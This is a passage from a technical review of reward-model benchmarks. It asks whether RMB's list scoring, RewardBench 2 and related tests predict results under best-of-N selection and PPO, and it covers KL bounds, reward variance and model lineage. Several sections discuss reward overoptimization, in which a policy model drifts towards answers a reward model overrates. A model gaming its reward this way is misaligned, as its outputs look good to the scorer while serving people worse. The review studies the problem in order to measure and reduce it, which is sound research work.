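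Going from two answers to five raises the correlation by 0.02 to 0.03 and more than halves the margin for accuracy. Scoring only the top choice of the five adds 0.010 under best-of-N sampling and nothing under PPO. That 0.010 is about the size of the noise, as Kendall's τ shows. τ is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total. Apart from rare ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so it ranks reward models exactly as accuracy does. Its correlations should therefore match those for accuracy over all ten pairs, but they differ by 0.009 and 0.015.

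Five answers per prompt also provide more data than two, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of answers fixed. Adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. They then fixed the number of comparisons annotators would have to make and simulated annotators who sometimes err. Under best-of-N sampling, more answers per prompt still helped, with quickly diminishing returns when the number of comparisons was small. Under PPO, more answers per prompt gave no significant advantage. In their conference slides, Wen and colleagues recommend more answers per prompt for a fixed budget without mentioning this exception.

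Another experiment by Wen and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that comparisons with the best answer matter most for selection. They built pairs of answers from different parts of the true ranking. Under best-of-N sampling, accuracy predicted regret best when the better answer came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. Under PPO, it predicted regret best on pairs with a top answer and a middling one. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy model further towards high-reward answers, so errors near the top do more harm.

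### Lists against pairs on the same answers

The best evidence for RMB's scoring rule comes from a later study in mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reward models with 16 benchmark designs. In two of these designs, they scored the same answers both by average accuracy over the pairs and by RMB's rule that the correct answer must beat every incorrect one.

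They compared each design with the degree of overoptimization. To measure overoptimization, they ran best-of-N sampling up to N = 1,024 and plotted two curves, one for the true quality of the selected answers and one for the reward model's scores for them. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true-quality curve. The table gives r², the square of the Pearson correlation, using the correctness of the answers as their true quality.

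| Test design | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as policy model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as policy model |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, one incorrect | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| One correct, nine incorrect: average over pairs | 0.854 | 0.637 |
| One correct, nine incorrect: must beat all nine | 0.936 | 0.804 |

Here, eight more incorrect answers add less than 0.04, while the all-or-nothing rule adds 0.08 for one policy model and 0.17 for the other. Wen and colleagues found the opposite. The all-or-nothing rule also does better in a second comparison, with three correct and three incorrect answers.

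Part of the gain may come from using r², which can rise when all-or-nothing scoring spreads out the scores of good reward models, as it does in RMB, even if their order stays the same. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using rank correlations. The outcome, overoptimization, is also closer to the list test than to training, because it measures how well reward models select answers. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark by this outcome alone. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization reached only 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83.

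Later benchmarks often report both kinds of score. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building and testing Chinese reward models, uses several answers per prompt, following Wen and colleagues, and reports both accuracy over all pairs and the share of prompts with every pair ordered correctly. *RMGAP* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy and a best-of-N accuracy measure adopted from Zhou and colleagues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes earlier attempts to link benchmarks to downstream performance, including RMB's, for relying on indirect evidence such as generic judgments by language models.

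### Lists, prompts or labels

The main question is whether RMB predicts better than RewardBench because of its lists, its prompts and answers, or its labels. The choice of answers can matter far more than the format. When Kim and colleagues followed RewardBench's design for mathematics, with human-written solutions as the correct answers and output from an early version of GPT-4 as the incorrect ones, r² was 0.03 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. It was 0.82 when they used a machine-written correct solution and an incorrect one from a random model, still with one pair per prompt. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the machine-written ones 407, so differences in style probably hid differences in correctness.

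Accuracy also predicts better when the test prompts resemble those of the task, at least for selection. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.610 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at 0.343 at most. Frick and colleagues' human-preference test had a similar advantage, since its pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena.

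None of these studies isolates the effect of labels. Frick and colleagues used Arena voters both to label the pairs and to judge the trained models, and Wen and colleagues used the same reward model for both purposes. A shared judge, like GPT-4 in RMB's experiment, can raise the correlation whether a test uses pairs or lists. To separate the three explanations, researchers could split RMB's lists into pairs so that both tests use identical answers. They could then have people relabel the answers and compare the two tests' predictions for several dozen reward models.

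Zhou and colleagues could reply that neither of the October 2024 studies tested their exact rule. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may hide the overoptimization that a list test would detect. Wen and colleagues used a reward model as the ground truth, and the models they tested against it differed mainly in random label noise. Real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a bias towards long answers. One of the two studies also supports RMB's use of several answers per prompt, and the other supports its use of data from real users. This reply is a better defence of RMB as a benchmark than of winner-only scoring, whose main support is Kim and colleagues' result on selecting answers in mathematics.

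## Whether skill at selection carries over to training

The result that most favours winner-only scoring, from Kim and colleagues, concerns the choice among finished answers. But reinforcement learning changes the policy model itself, so a reward model that selects well may still train badly. Training can push the policy model towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates, or stall because the reward model gives typical answers nearly equal scores. A test that checks only the order of a fixed set of answers, whether in pairs or lists, can miss both problems.

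### How far each method moves a policy model

Researchers measure how far optimization has moved a policy model by its KL divergence from the starting model. For each answer the new model writes, they divide the answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the model comes to favour answers it used to write rarely.

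Best-of-N sampling has a ceiling:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from how selection changes each answer's probability. Each possible answer has a percentile u, from 0 to 1, according to its reward-model score. An answer at u outscores the other N − 1 answers with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers is the right-hand side of the formula. Repeated answers and tied scores make the true value smaller.

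The ceiling is 0.81 for the five answers in RMB's selection experiment and 2.50 for the 32 answers per prompt in Frick and colleagues' data. It is only 6.16 for the 1,280 answers that Wen and colleagues used.

Best-of-N selection can make an answer at most N times as probable as before. Suppose that a policy model writes a certain bad answer once in 1,000 attempts and that the reward model gives it the top score. Best-of-five sampling would return it about once in 200 prompts. PPO has no such limit. It samples many thousands of answers during training, so it will probably sample the bad one, make it more probable and then sample it more often. If the bad answer became the policy model's only answer, the KL divergence from the original model would be log 1,000, or 6.91. Developers usually reduce the reward as KL divergence grows, which discourages this drift but sets no fixed limit.

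*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the resulting overoptimization with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the preference data used to train smaller reward models, then grades the answers those models favour. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but do not remove it. The gold-model set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

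PPO can produce a much wider range of outcomes than selection. *Personalized RewardBench* used each of six reward models both to select from 16 answers by a small Qwen model and to train that model with PPO, without a KL penalty. Another language model graded how well the answers met individual users' requirements. Without selection or PPO, the Qwen model averaged 0.136. Selection raised the average with every reward model, to between 0.179 and 0.226. After PPO, the averages ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and training with two of the reward models had made the Qwen model worse. With InternLM2-20B-Reward, the score on questions about society and culture rose from 0.138 to 0.193 under selection but fell to 0.009 under PPO.

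### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

PPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods sample answers, then make those that score above average more probable and the rest less probable. If all the answers score nearly the same, none is far from the average and the policy model hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their key quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of a policy model's answers and the mean of those scores. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

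1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance also keeps the training signal from growing quickly, so the policy model cannot recover quickly from a slow start.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but does not change the result of either RMB test. Razin and colleagues found that such uniform rescaling did not change the trends in their experiments, since it amplifies the noise too. Uneven gaps matter more, as in the following example, where two reward models, X and Y, score five answers.

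| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C, D and E | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Variance over all five answers | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Variance for a weak policy model that writes B, C, D and E equally often | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Variance for a strong policy model that writes A and B equally often | 0.25 | 3.4 |

X and Y rank the answers identically, so they get the same result on every pair and every list. Their overall variances are also similar, so putting them on a common scale would change little. But for the weak policy model, X gives 100 times as much variance as Y, because Y's one large gap involves an answer that this policy model never writes. For the strong policy model, Y gives almost 14 times as much variance as X.

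Razin and colleagues proved general versions of both points. For any starting policy model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one works by scoring a single good answer much higher than all the others. They also proved that two policy models of equal quality can need different reward models. Both proofs assume a simplified policy model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. They also concern only the speed of training, and don't show whether a slow reward model would produce better answers in the end. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is still always optimal.

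It is also unclear how large the gaps between rewards should be. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that if people only compare answers, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the order of the answers. Zhou and colleagues had numerical grades from GPT-4, but their two formulas use only the order of those grades.

### Reward variance in experiments

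Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with a simpler relative of PPO. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's answers and answers from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
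|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on Pythia's answers and −0.51 when it was measured on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The compressed version of ArmoRM trained the policy model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the original ArmoRM was slower at first than one of the reward models trained to imitate it, although with longer training the gains from the imitating models levelled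 off sooner and could reverse.

The negative correlations are largely due to the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Reward variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the other five models in the same order, so either would predict the order of their training results equally well. The experiment shows that variance can matter separately from accuracy, but not how often it does among ordinary reward models.

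The last two columns of the table raise a more practical problem for RMB. Of the five reward models, the one least accurate on Pythia's answers is the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers, and Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind work badly for training. RMB's answers come from 14 language models other than Pythia, so both its pairs and its lists could favour such a reward model.

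A second experiment used four public reward models with policy models from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model depended on the policy model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy model, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. High variance alone is therefore no better a guide to choosing a reward model for training than accuracy alone.

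### RewardBench 2 and the role of lineage

The closest large follow-up to RMB's list test is RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six categories. Five use lists of four answers. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score depends partly on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones, whereas RMB's tests don't measure the size of the gaps.

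The strong link that Malik and colleagues found with best-of-N results was a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The reward models chose among 16 answers by the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven outside tests. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
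|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

"Familiar" here means that the reward model's training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selecting Tulu's answers, yet PPO with them achieved little. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the policy model's lineage. This requirement covers later training as well as the base model, because Tulu and Llama Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

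The Llama-based reward models could rank Tulu's initial answers well, so poor ranking at the start of training probably doesn't explain their failure. They may have misranked the answers that appeared later in training, or the gaps between their scores may have been unhelpful for training, but the published results don't show which.

The Spearman correlations below, calculated from Malik and colleagues' tables, compare how well lists and pairs predict PPO results. The last column excludes the five reward models with a different lineage or unfamiliar prompts.

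| Predictor of the PPO result | All 17 reward models | 12 matched reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 result | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RewardBench 2, mostly lists | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| RewardBench, pairs | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| PPE human preferences, pairs | 0.18 | 0.52 |

The correlation between unrelated rankings of 17 models would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, so none of the predictors worked across the full set. Among the 12 matched reward models, list and pair tests predicted about equally well, but most of the correlation comes from the three poor models. The PPO results of the other nine are all within 1.2 points of each other. Across all 17 models, best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.14 with PPO results, so even a list test that predicted best-of-16 results perfectly would have had the same weak correlation.

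### Newer tests

A benchmark of cultural awareness gives a more favourable result. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used RMB's format to build 8,576 lists covering ten cultures. For 20 reward models, each selecting from 16 answers, list scores correlated strongly with results on three cultural tests. They also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares answers to the same prompt. The r² between list scores and training results was above 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench's pairs.

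This is the best evidence that a list score can predict training results. It is weaker evidence for the list format itself, because M-RewardBench uses general questions while both the lists and the final tests are about culture. It is also hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' finding, since Zhang and colleagues' reward models had varied base models too.

The six reward models' accuracy on the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* had a Spearman correlation of only 0.26 with their best-of-16 results and 0.37 with their PPO results. Six models are too few to distinguish either value from zero. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings correlate at 0.94, so in this case skill at selection did carry over to training. None of the six shared the policy model's lineage, so lineage could not explain the differences among them as it did in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

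Reward models with similar pairwise scores can produce very different results in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks, each used to test pairs. The reward rose steadily during training with both, but the policy model trained with one of them collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. Testing on lists can sometimes show a larger difference between reward models than testing on pairs. On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), two reward models scored 68.4% and 67.0% on pairs but 44.8% and 36.6% on lists. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), however, pairwise accuracy and best-of-four selection put three ways of training a reward model in the same order. Neither comparison establishes whether lists would predict training results better than pairs.

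The choice of questions may again matter more than the format. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared its own generative reward models with discriminative ones trained on the same data. The discriminative models scored two to three points higher on RewardBench but did worse in 18 of 20 comparisons of best-of-eight selection. RM-Bench, which also uses pairs, agreed with the selection results, putting the generative models ahead by more than eight points.

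*PoEM* (2026) instead predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policy models. Its experiments include PPO with ten public reward models. Unlike a fixed set of labelled answers, this method can account for the policy model and training algorithm.

### The case for testing selection anyway

Zhou and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results are not contradicted by experiments in which skill at selection failed to predict PPO results. Best-of-N sampling is also an alignment method in its own right. A developer who uses it needs a reward model that picks good answers, regardless of how quickly that reward model would train a policy model. *RMGAP* makes a narrower claim for best-of-N accuracy, that it measures usefulness for "inference-time selection".

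Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, used best-of-N scoring for four of their five categories of long answers. This scoring exposed a practical weakness that a test of pairs would not reveal in generative reward models trained to compare pairs. When asked to choose the best of four answers, one such model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, failed to give a valid reply 69% of the time.

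Reward models also select answers for training. In rejection sampling, which the developers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 used, a reward model picks the best of several answers and the policy model learns from the chosen ones. Best-of-N sampling is also a common way to build preference data, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), and Frick and colleagues used it for DPO. In both cases, if the reward model chooses the wrong answer as best, a bad example enters the training data.

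For a single round of such training, a list test on the policy model's own answers would closely match the reward model's task. But each round starts from the model that the previous one produced, so over several rounds the policy model can move well beyond the best-of-N ceiling. The original lists then become less and less like the answers the reward model has to judge.
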